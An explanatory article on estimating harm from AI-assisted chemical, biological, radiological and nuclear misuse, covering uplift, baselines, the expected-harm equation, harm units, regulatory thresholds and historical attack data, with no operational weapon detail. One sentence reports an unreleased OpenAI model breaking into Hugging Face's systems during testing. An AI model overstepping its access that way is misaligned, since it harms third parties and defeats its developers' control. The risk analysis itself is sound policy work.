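# Quantifying harm from AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse

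## What does it mean to quantify harm from CBRN misuse?

Quantifying harm from CBRN misuse means estimating how much damage people could do with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and how much of that damage would result from AI assistance. Estimates can be in deaths, casualties (people killed or injured) or money. AI companies can use them to decide whether to release a model and with what protections, and regulators can use them to judge those decisions.

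Chemical weapons poison people with toxic substances. Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or use the toxins that organisms make. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. Research on AI covers the four unevenly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles severe risks, places biological and chemical weapons among the areas the company tracks most closely. It puts biological weapons first because they could cause more severe harm. It lists nuclear and radiological weapons only as a subject for further research, partly because governments classify much of the necessary knowledge, so outsiders cannot study the question fully.

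### Novices, uplift and the baseline

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. It excludes accidents and cases where an AI system causes harm without anyone intending it.

Most of the work on CBRN misuse concerns the novice, a person without specialist training in the weapon's field. Companies define this group differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording used by three of them. OpenAI includes anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", while Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors", which describes resources more than training. A biology student and a person who has never worked in a laboratory could both be called novices in ordinary speech, but their chances of success differ, so an estimate for one cannot simply be applied to the other.

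Uplift is how much using AI raises a person's chance of success, compared with using the other tools available. If one novice in a hundred would succeed without AI and three would succeed with it, the uplift is two percentage points, or a tripling. Experts can get uplift too. *Risky Business*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), notes that OpenAI treats "novice uplift" and help to experts as two separate concerns. Novices get more attention because they far outnumber experts, so even a small rise in their success rate could matter.

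Textbooks, search engines and teachers already give a novice some help, and uplift counts only what AI adds to that. Similarly, baseline risk is the risk that would exist without the AI system being assessed, and marginal risk is the risk with the system minus the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses an attacker who makes little or no use of AI as the baseline. For its biology threshold, OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared.

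The choice of baseline can greatly change how much risk a model appears to add. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak protections, a new model may add a lot of risk compared with 2021 but very little compared with a world that already contains the rival's model. If every developer used the second comparison, each could truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total kept rising. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards when a rival has released such a model, but only if it judges that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, says publicly that it is doing so, and stays more protective than the rival.

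### Hazard and harm

Risk analysts distinguish hazards from harms. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) defines a hazard as the source of risk and harm as the adverse outcome that actually occurs. For AI misuse, the hazard is what a system can do, such as giving a beginner competent help with laboratory problems, and the harm is what happens to people as a result.

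The same model capability can lead to quite different amounts of harm. Before a capability causes harm, somebody must want to carry out an attack, get access to the model, obtain useful answers from it and then complete the physical work. OpenAI has pointed out that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. The amount of harm also depends on how a company releases the model. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier, which they set at 1 for a model that the public can reach through the company's servers. The multiplier falls below 1 when the company restricts access to vetted users, and it can rise above 1 when the company publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run and modify a copy.

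Companies mostly base their rules on hazard, using capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives novices meaningful assistance "that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI will not release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

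SaferAI, the nonprofit where Murray and most of Touzet's co-authors work, argues that a threshold of this kind cannot show whether the safeguards are sufficient. Checking whether safeguards reduce harm to an acceptable level requires an estimate of the harm without them, an estimate with them, and a level that counts as acceptable. A capability threshold provides none of these. Touzet and colleagues argue that developers have tended to treat a capability score as the output of a risk model, when it is an input.

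OpenAI's wording largely supports this. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides whether the safeguards are good enough after reading a report that must cover how well they work and what risk remains. The framework sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. The threshold is also vague about scale. As a commentator observed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it is unclear whether a model would have to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them, a ten-thousandfold difference. Other companies' frameworks have similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI's framework a score of 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a numerical severity multiplied by a numerical probability.

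Thresholds still have advantages. A company can test a capability before release but can observe harm only afterwards, and a threshold can trigger precautions while the evidence is still incomplete. In 2025, for example, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices, according to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model met that threshold. SaferAI's objection is that once a company has decided a model needs safeguards, the label "High" does little to help it decide how strong they should be.

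The threshold may change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing and another came close to OpenAI's most serious cybersecurity level (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The biological category was still in use that November, when OpenAI rated both of its new GPT-6.2 models High for biology and chemistry (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*).

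### The basic equation

To get from hazard to harm, researchers use a risk model, an explicit chain of quantities that ends in an estimate of harm. Both Murray and colleagues and Anterola and colleagues start from the same three terms:

**annual expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success**

"Expected" here means the average over all the ways a year could turn out, each weighted by its probability, not a prediction for any particular year.

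AI could change every term:

- **Attempts per year.** People who would never have tried might come to think an attack is within their reach, and people who would have tried anyway might try more often. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker separately for this reason.
- **Probability of success.** AI might supply missing knowledge or help an attacker recover from mistakes. Uplift studies try to measure this term.
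- **Harm per success.** Help over the whole course of an attack might make a successful one larger than it would otherwise have been.

The terms can also offset each other. If AI mainly attracts less capable people, the number of attempts will rise, but the average success rate will rise less than expected or even fall.

The middle term usually covers several steps, all of which have to succeed. Suppose an invented attack has three steps with success chances of 50%, 20% and 10%, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. If AI raises the first step to 75% and the second to 40% but doesn't change the third, the overall chance becomes 3%. Even if AI made the first two steps certain, the attacker would still fail 90% of the time at the third. This is why analysts ask which steps AI helps with, and why a model that is excellent at supplying information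 may add less risk than one would expect from its test scores when the hard part of the task is physical. The difficult step no longer limits the risk in this way if the attacker can find a way around it.

As an example with invented figures, suppose that without AI there are 2 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and that a success kills 500 people. The expected toll is 2 × 0.01 × 500, or 10 deaths a year. If AI triples the success rate and changes nothing else, the expected toll is 30 deaths a year and the marginal risk is 20. If AI also doubles the number of attempts, the expected toll is 60 deaths a year.

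| Case | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths per year | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2 | 1% | 500 | 10 | – |
| AI doubles attempts only | 4 | 1% | 500 | 20 | 10 |
| AI triples success only | 2 | 3% | 500 | 30 | 20 |
| AI does both | 4 | 3% | 500 | 60 | 50 |

Separately, the two effects add 10 and 20 deaths a year, but together they add 50. This is because the terms multiply, so each extra attempt is also more dangerous. A study that measures uplift in the success rate but assumes that the number of attempts stays the same will miss part of the marginal risk.

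The figure of "10 deaths a year" is a long-run average, not a description of a typical year. With two attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, an attack succeeds about once in fifty years and kills 500 people. In nearly all years, nobody dies. In the last row, an attack succeeds about once in eight years. Even then, a decade without a successful attack would not be very surprising and would not prove the estimate wrong.

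The example also illustrates SaferAI's complaint. Suppose the company adds safeguards that cut the success rate of AI-assisted attackers from 3% to 1.5%, while the number of attempts stays at 4. The expected toll drops from 60 to 30 deaths a year, and the marginal risk from 50 to 20. The underlying model is as capable as before and still exceeds the same capability threshold, so only the harm estimate changes. Deciding whether 20 is low enough would require a limit in the same unit. Nuclear regulators adopted numerical limits on risk decades ago.

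A full assessment repeats the calculation for each kind of attacker and attack, subtracts the baseline from the AI-assisted figure, and adds up the differences. Estimating the inputs is much harder than writing the formula. Anterola and colleagues estimated a dollar figure for cyberattacks, but for biology they gave no values for the number of attempts or the harm per success because they found the evidence too thin to support any.

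### Ranges instead of single numbers

The 1% success rate is uncertain. An honest estimator would say that it is probably around 1%, could well be half or double that, and might conceivably be ten times higher. A probability distribution shows how likely each possible value is. A 90% interval summarizes the distribution by giving a range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If the estimator judges well, about nine in ten of these intervals will contain the true value.

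Murray and colleagues get their distributions by asking experts for a best guess of each quantity, its lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. The researchers then fit a curve to the answers. The curve's width represents how uncertain the expert is about a quantity such as the average success rate. Chance is a separate source of uncertainty, because even an expert who knew the rate exactly could not predict which attempt would succeed.

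The analyst then has to multiply several uncertain quantities together, and can do this with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each quantity from its distribution, multiplies the values, records the result, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The results form a distribution, from which the analyst can read an average and a 90% interval.

We can add 90% intervals to the invented example's central values for the case without AI: 1 to 4 attempts a year, a success rate of 0.2% to 5%, and 50 to 5,000 deaths per success. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.1 deaths a year, and multiplying the high ends gives 1,000. That range is too wide, because the three quantities are unlikely to all be at the same extreme at once. If each follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that may be off by a factor in either direction, the simulated 90% interval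 is roughly 0.6 to 180 deaths a year.

The median result is still 10, but the average is about 47. A small share of the draws combine a high success rate with a very high toll, which pulls the average up, and the low draws cannot offset them because they cannot fall below zero. Since expected deaths are an average, including the uncertainty makes the estimate nearly five times larger than simply multiplying the same best guesses. Two analysts who agree on every best guess can therefore report different expected tolls, and a reader needs to know whether a published figure is the median or the average.

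A simulation cannot correct poor inputs. Its results also depend on how the quantities relate to one another. Drawing each quantity separately treats them as unrelated, which is doubtful with AI. A more capable model might attract more attackers and also make each one more likely to succeed, so high values would tend to occur together. Separate draws would then underestimate how likely the worst outcomes are.

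## In what unit should the harm be counted?

The basic equation works with any measure of harm, as long as the analyst uses the same one throughout. The examples so far have counted deaths, but an analyst could instead measure harm in casualties, lost years of healthy life or money. The choice can reverse the ranking of two attacks.

Suppose attack A kills 10 people and injures 1,000, while attack B kills 50 and injures nobody. B is five times worse if harm is counted in deaths, but A is about twenty times worse if it is counted in casualties, meaning deaths plus injuries (1,010 against 50).

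Deaths are easier to define and check than injuries, but a death count leaves out A's 1,000 injured people. A casualty count includes them, but it counts somebody who spends an afternoon in hospital the same as somebody who dies. It also depends on who qualifies as injured. If 900 of the 1,000 needed only a check-up, a stricter definition would cut A's casualties from 1,010 to 110, though a hospital planner would still want the larger number.

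### Years of healthy life

Health economists avoid this problem by measuring death and illness in the same unit, years of healthy life. A death counts as a loss of the healthy years the person would otherwise have had. An injury counts as the years it lasts, multiplied by the share of full health the person loses. One common version is the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which equals one year in full health. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) assigns the QALY a monetary value when it analyses new regulations, and *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the current figures.

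If each death in the example takes away 40 healthy years, attack B takes away 2,000 years and the deaths in attack A take away 400. The injuries in A add only about 42 years if each injured person loses half of their health for a month, so B is still worse. If each instead loses a quarter of their health for 40 years, the injuries add 10,000 years and A is far worse. A becomes worse than B when the average injury takes away more than 1.6 healthy years.

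| Unit | Attack A (10 dead, 1,000 injured) | Attack B (50 dead) | Worse attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 10 | 50 | B |
| Casualties | 1,010 | 50 | A |
| Healthy life-years, brief injuries | 442 | 2,000 | B |
| Healthy life-years, lasting injuries | 10,400 | 2,000 | A |

To count life-years, the analyst needs to know how old the victims would be and how long they would stay ill. For an attack without precedent, both are guesses. Life-years also give a young person's death more weight than an old person's, and people disagree about whether that is fair.

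US regulators recently reversed their position on the related question of whether a child's death should count for more than an adult's. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value children's lives at twice the adult figure. It withdrew the policy in February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had objected that there was "no sound rationale" for the approach.

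### Converting deaths into money

Counting harm in money lets an analyst add up harms that share no other unit, such as deaths and contaminated buildings, and compare the total directly with the cost of safeguards. To include deaths, the analyst must put a price on them, and government economists use the value of a statistical life.

The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. EPA stresses that this is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

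Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applies this method to AI misuse. The report, from the research nonprofit GovAI, estimates that certain future AI capabilities could add 12,000 expected deaths a year from epidemics that lone attackers start, if nobody adds further safeguards. Righetti values each death at about $8.75 million, a figure from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA):

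**12,000 deaths a year × $8.75 million per death = $105 billion a year**

Righetti rounds this to $100 billion.

Other US agencies use higher values. The Department of Transportation (DOT) uses $14.2 million for 2025, and Kearsley gives $14.1 million as HHS's central estimate. A memo from FEMA's parent department, Homeland Security, advised the department's economists to use $13.2 million (Houser and Sunstein, 2024, *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life*). With DOT's figure, the same 12,000 deaths come to about $170 billion.

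The price put on a death also changes over time. DOT's value was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and real incomes, so the same death toll now costs over 50% more. A government can even stop pricing deaths. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) says that EPA used to value a life at about $11.7 million in its air-pollution rules but no longer counts the lives those rules save. If an estimate also gives the number of deaths, readers can apply a different price.

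The method may also not suit a catastrophe. Economists designed it for small risks. Spread over the world's roughly eight billion people, 12,000 expected deaths a year is such a risk, about 1.5 in a million per person, and $105 billion is about $13 per person. The method is harder to defend for an epidemic that has actually happened. Righetti's central estimate is that one would kill 2.5 million people, which at $8.75 million each would come to about $22 trillion. The amount people will pay to avoid a tiny risk is weak evidence of how much a society would lose if millions died. A pandemic would also kill people all over the world, many of them in countries where people have much less to spend on safety than Americans do.

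The $105 billion covers only deaths, not illness, fear, the cost of decontamination or the output lost while people stay at home or businesses close. Righetti acknowledges that epidemics also cause economic and educational harm and damage the health of survivors, and covers the economic losses separately in an appendix. Adding lost output to the total risks counting the future earnings of the dead twice, because what people will pay to stay alive already partly reflects the income they expect.

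For some weapons, the omitted costs could be most of the harm. A radiological attack that killed nobody but left a city centre unusable would cost nothing by this method. The omission could also change which of attacks A and B ranks as worse. At DOT's value, the deaths in B come to $710 million and those in A to $142 million, so B looks worse. But A would have the higher total if its injuries, clean-up and lost business came to more than $568 million.

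Some harms are hard to express in any of these units. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) includes damage to human rights and unwelcome changes in social norms among the severe harms that AI could cause. It recommends that developers quantify what they can and describe the rest in words.

### Per attempt, per year, and the chance of a given toll

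A figure such as "60 expected deaths" also needs a denominator, because it could refer to one attempt, one year or the whole period in which a model is available. In the invented example from the previous section, AI doubles the number of attempts, triples the success rate and leaves the toll of a successful attempt at 500 deaths. Expected deaths therefore triple per attempt but rise sixfold in total.

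| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per attempt | 5 | 15 | 3 times |
| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 60 | 6 times |
| Chance of at least 500 deaths in a year | 2.0% | 11.5% | about 6 times |
| Chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a year | 0.01% | 0.5% | about 50 times |

Harm per attempt can be estimated without knowing how many people will try, which is often the hardest number to find. It is useful for comparing two models, or two sets of safeguards, when the attacker is the same. However, it leaves out any harm that AI causes by encouraging more people to try. Harm per year includes the harm from those extra attempts and can be compared with other causes of death.

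The last two rows of the table give the probability that a year's death toll will reach a given size. In this example, a toll of 1,000 requires two successful attacks in the same year. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the probability of reaching that toll rises about fiftyfold, while expected deaths rise only sixfold. AI can therefore increase the risk of the worst years much more than it increases the average death toll.

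An exceedance curve shows the probability that the toll will exceed each possible level. Insurers use such curves for hurricanes and earthquakes because losses in an average year are a poor guide to losses in a year that could bankrupt them.

Two hazards with the same average show what the curve adds. One kills exactly 1,000 people every year. The other has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million people, and otherwise kills nobody. The expected toll is the same:

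- 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 deaths a year
- 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths a year

Over ten years, the first hazard kills 10,000 people. The second has a 99% chance of killing nobody and a 1% chance of killing at least a million.

The exceedance curve for the first hazard stays at 100% up to a toll of 1,000, then drops to zero. The curve for the second stays at 0.1% up to a toll of a million, then also drops to zero. The area under each curve is the expected toll, which is 1,000 for both hazards, so a reader cannot work out the curve from the average alone.

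People disagree about whether the difference should matter. If every death counts equally, a government that faces many unrelated risks will save the most lives in the long run by ranking them by expected deaths. On that view, the two hazards deserve the same effort. One reply is that a million deaths in one year would overwhelm hospitals and disrupt essential services, which would kill more people, but an analyst could include those further deaths in the toll. A harder objection to answer is that a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk does not average out within anyone's lifetime, so the long-run average is little comfort to a society that loses a million people.

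Rare, very deadly epidemics can account for much of the average death toll. Most of the sources that Righetti compares imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Without the small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million people, the range falls to 0.4 to 1.1 million. Two experts could therefore agree about every smaller epidemic and still report very different averages. Exceedance curves could show where they disagree. Raman and colleagues similarly advise developers to map the likelihood of intolerable outcomes to different levels of severity.

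### How companies and laws define the harm

Current company and legal definitions mix these units, and their thresholds differ widely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the highest threshold, with severe harm starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the most severe risks get enough attention, and that its safeguards also address smaller harms.

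*California SB 53* (2025, AGORA copy), a state law on the most advanced AI models enacted in September 2025, sets a much lower threshold. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that, in a single incident, such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. For CBRN weapons, the model must have provided "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one.

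The bill that New York lawmakers passed in June 2025 used a different threshold, covering the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage (Transparency Coalition, *Guide to the RAISE Act*, 2025). In March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought the law closer to California's (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, 2026). The amendment uses California's thresholds and excludes a fall in the value of equity, such as company shares, from property damage (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

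To explain how it complies with such laws, OpenAI adopted a second definition in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The framework covers risks of severe harm "including" more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. OpenAI therefore uses "severe harm" to mean thousands of deaths in one document and as few as 51 in another. It acknowledges that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. Unlike California's definition, the newer one does not mention injuries, although the word "including" leaves room for them.

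The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets no minimum toll. Companies can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act (Future of Life Institute, *Code of Practice Explorer*). The Act defines systemic risk by its significant impact on the EU market, including through harm to public health, safety or society as a whole.

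| Text | Number of people | Money | What the threshold measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Size of the harm, with no time period |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property damage or loss | One incident |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | One incident |
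| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss, excluding equity | One incident |
| EU, *Code of Practice* | No number | No amount | Significant impact on the EU market |

Counting injuries can change which attack exceeds a threshold. Attack B, with exactly 50 deaths, falls just short of California's threshold, while Attack A, with only 10 deaths, exceeds it if at least 41 of its 1,000 injuries are serious. Neither attack reaches the fatality figure in OpenAI's governance framework, and both fall far below the threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*.

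The money thresholds differ in what they include as well as in size. "Economic damage" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is broad enough to cover lost output. The California and New York thresholds refer to property, so a scare that closed businesses for weeks but damaged nothing would probably not count.

The value of a statistical life gives a rough check on whether each text's figures for deaths and money are consistent. At DOT's $14.2 million per life, 51 deaths are worth about $720 million, fairly close to California's $1 billion. OpenAI's figures are further apart, since 2,000 deaths are worth about $28 billion, while "hundreds of billions" implies at least $200 billion, or about 14,000 deaths. Under OpenAI's figures, a purely economic attack would have to do much more damage than a lethal one to qualify as severe.

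California's law also sets its own baseline. It excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website, but not a rival's chatbot. New York's amendment has the same exclusion. This wording avoids the problem described earlier, in which every company measures its model against the others and finds little added risk.

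None of the numerical thresholds is expressed as expected harm per year. The California and New York laws cover a "foreseeable and material" risk of an incident above a certain size, but give no probability at which a risk becomes material. Companies that sign the EU Code agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, and one of the Code's sample formats pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. But companies may also express their estimates with a word such as "moderate", and the Code requires them to define their risk tiers by model capabilities, with risk estimates as an optional addition.

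OpenAI's definition of severe harm concerns how much harm occurs, not a yearly average. Righetti concludes that the extra $100 billion a year would meet the definition, but that figure averages rare epidemics over many years without one, and OpenAI's wording is "hundreds of billions". An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would be severe by OpenAI's definition whether its yearly probability was 1% or one in a million. A thousand attacks that each killed 12 people would also cause 12,000 deaths a year, but none of them would reach even California's threshold unless it seriously injured dozens of others or destroyed a great deal of property.

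## What can past attacks and attempts tell us?

The basic equation uses the number of attempts per year, the success rate and the toll per successful attempt. Past attacks give rough figures for all three for chemical weapons. They are much less informative about biological attacks that start an epidemic, because there is no known case since the Second World War.

### The main attacks and who carried them out

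In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious commune in Oregon, contaminated restaurant food with *Salmonella*, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. They hoped to keep local people from voting in a county election. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) reports that 751 people fell ill and none died.

Ten years later the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo began attacking people with the nerve agent sarin. The cult killed seven people in Matsumoto in June 1994. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

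In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and the US Congress, and five people died. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives the number of infections as 17, but the usual count is 22, of whom 17 survived.

Together these attacks killed 25 people. None killed enough people to meet California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but the Tokyo attack meets it if at least 38 of its injuries were serious. States have done far more harm. Turner and colleagues cite estimates of up to 400,000 casualties from Japan's biological warfare in China, but that programme employed over 10,000 people.

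Most of the people who led the technical work were not novices. A licensed nurse ran the Rajneeshees' effort, with support from the commune's medical company and its laboratory. The chemist who led the Tokyo attack had a master's degree in organic chemistry (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023, *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear*). Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax case, did research on anthrax. The nurse comes closest to being a novice, and OpenAI's broad definition of the term would probably cover her.

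Aum also tried biological weapons, and failed. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, describes a programme with millions of dollars, a leader who had done doctoral studies in virology, and a medical doctor among its senior members. The group released large amounts of material on several occasions in the early 1990s and apparently harmed nobody. Because the same organisation succeeded with chemical weapons, an analyst cannot simply apply a chemical success rate to a biological attack.

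Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from interviews with cult members in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). Danzig attributed the difference between the cult's chemical and biological work to practical experience. He said a trained chemist could follow a recipe, but for biology "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

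Bleek is more cautious about generalising from Aum. He thinks its failures came as much from bungling as from the difficulty of the task, and that a later group might be more careful. How much AI could have helped Aum depends on which explanation is right, because advice can correct careless mistakes more easily than it can replace practice.

### What the databases count

Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, so analysts turn to databases of smaller incidents and failed plots. The main one is the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database from START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. It now holds 593 events from 1990 to 2024, according to START's *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Suite*. Tin and colleagues analysed an earlier version with 565 events up to 2020, in which 980 people died and 7,649 were injured.

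| Weapon | Events | Deaths | Injuries | Deaths per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 434 | 965 | 7,540 | 2.2 |
| Biological | 123 | 19 | 59 | 0.15 |
| Radiological | 57 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Nuclear | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rows add up to more than the totals because an event with two types of weapon appears in both rows. The last column averages deaths over plots and threats as well as attacks. The figure of 0.15 deaths per biological event is therefore closer to a toll per attempt than to the toll of a successful attack, because it combines a few harmful events with many that harmed nobody.

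Righetti uses a later version to estimate how often people who want a CBRN weapon manage to obtain one.

| Attempts to obtain a weapon | Recorded | Succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| By individuals | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| Biological | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Biological, by individuals | 48 | 10 | 21% |

Individuals succeed about half as often as everyone else, whose success rate is 48%. The last row is the most relevant to a lone novice, but it is based on only ten successes. Even if the records were complete, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 34%.

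Obtaining a weapon is also far from enough to cause mass harm. Some weapons in the database are crude; Tin and colleagues found sewage among the biological agents. They report 19 deaths from biological events, which is less than one for each of the 26 successes Righetti counts, though the two counts come from slightly different versions of the database. Treating 21% as a lone attacker's chance of causing a disaster would ignore most of the steps at which Aum failed.

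Counts also depend on what the database's compilers include. Tin and colleagues' 123 biological events average about four a year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, or about one a year, and *From pandemics to preparedness* cites 33 biological terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019, or about 0.7 a year. An analyst's starting figure for attempts per year could therefore vary about sixfold depending on the source.

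Counts of chemical deaths differ even more. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* finds 353 incidents and only 44 deaths, while Tin and colleagues count 965 deaths over a shorter period. The 1970–2021 study lists seven deaths and 500 injuries for the Tokyo attack. Seven is Zanders's figure for Matsumoto, so this may be a mix-up of the two attacks.

Tin and colleagues' figures also imply a low injury count for Tokyo. They report that Iraq had the most injuries per event, at about 47, so Japan's 40 events could have caused at most about 1,900 injuries in total. That is roughly a third of the number Zanders gives for Tokyo alone. The most harmful attack in the record has no agreed casualty count.

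START's event database also leaves out criminal attacks without an ideological motive. A separate prototype database covers those, according to START's *Foundational Datasets*. The exclusion matters for estimating AI misuse because a chatbot could help a poisoner with a private grudge as easily as a terrorist.

### Attempts that nobody records

All these databases rely on public sources, so they miss plots that never became public. Righetti points out that US state and local authorities have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they have stopped, and police may choose not to publicise a case. Someone who gives up after a month of failed experiments may leave no trace. Tin and colleagues add that the database probably under-represents countries where the press is weak or restricted.

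Even actual attacks can go unrecognised. Investigators in Oregon first blamed the 1984 outbreak on poor food handling, and a congressman who said publicly that he suspected the Rajneeshees was accused of prejudice. Members of the commune confessed the following year. In Japan, police took samples after neighbours complained about one of Aum's biological releases, but nobody tested the samples until after the Tokyo attack. A database compiled in 1994 would have missed Aum's biological programme.

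Successes are easier to notice than failures, so recorded success rates are probably too high, as Righetti acknowledges. Of the 82 recorded attempts by individuals, 21 succeeded and 61 failed. If the record included every success but only a third of the failures, the true success rate would be 21 out of 204, or about 10% instead of 26%.

Databases can also contain events that never happened. START has criticised earlier datasets for making little effort to check whether the incidents they listed had happened.

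Public records may miss many people who intend to use the poison ricin. Righetti finds about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some experts told Righetti that more than 10 people a year intend to use it, over 30 times that rate. Their figure is a guess, and not everyone who intends to use a poison tries to. Worldwide, more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s have caused no mass casualties, according to an assessment cited by Alexe (2026) in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*.

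If the number of harmful attacks is known, a large number of hidden attempts would mean a lower success rate, not a higher baseline risk. But the number of attempts has a large effect on how much harm AI could add. Suppose successful attacks of some kind happen 0.03 times a year. That could be 0.3 attempts a year with a 10% success rate, or 10 attempts a year with a 0.3% success rate.

| | Few attempts, better odds | Many attempts, worse odds |
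|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.3 | 10 |
| Success rate without AI | 10% | 0.3% |
| Successes per year without AI | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Extra successes if AI doubles the success rate | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Extra successes if AI adds 10 percentage points | 0.03 | 1 |

The unrecorded attempts make no difference to the marginal risk if AI doubles everyone's chances of success, but they make it over 30 times larger if AI adds ten percentage points to those chances. Righetti's capability threshold describes the second kind of increase, because an AI system crosses it by enabling an extra 10% of people with science degrees to complete a difficult laboratory task. An estimate based on that threshold is therefore sensitive to unrecorded attempts.

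The number of attempts also changes over time. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism* finds peaks in 1978, 1995, 1998 and 2003, then a rise to 32 incidents in 2016 and a fall to three to five a year in 2020 and 2021. The average over the whole period is about seven a year, well below the 2016 count and above those for 2020 and 2021. Righetti notes a similar wave of jihadist attacks in the West, which rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s.

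A new wave could begin with a publicised attack that others copy, or with news coverage that makes a weapon seem achievable. It is hard to predict which events will have this effect. Righetti cites evidence that COVID-19 did not seem to make biological weapons more prominent for ISIS or al-Qaeda, although individuals acting alone may react differently.

### Estimating a rate from zero events

Righetti defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. No one is known to have deliberately caused one in the roughly 80 years since the Second World War.

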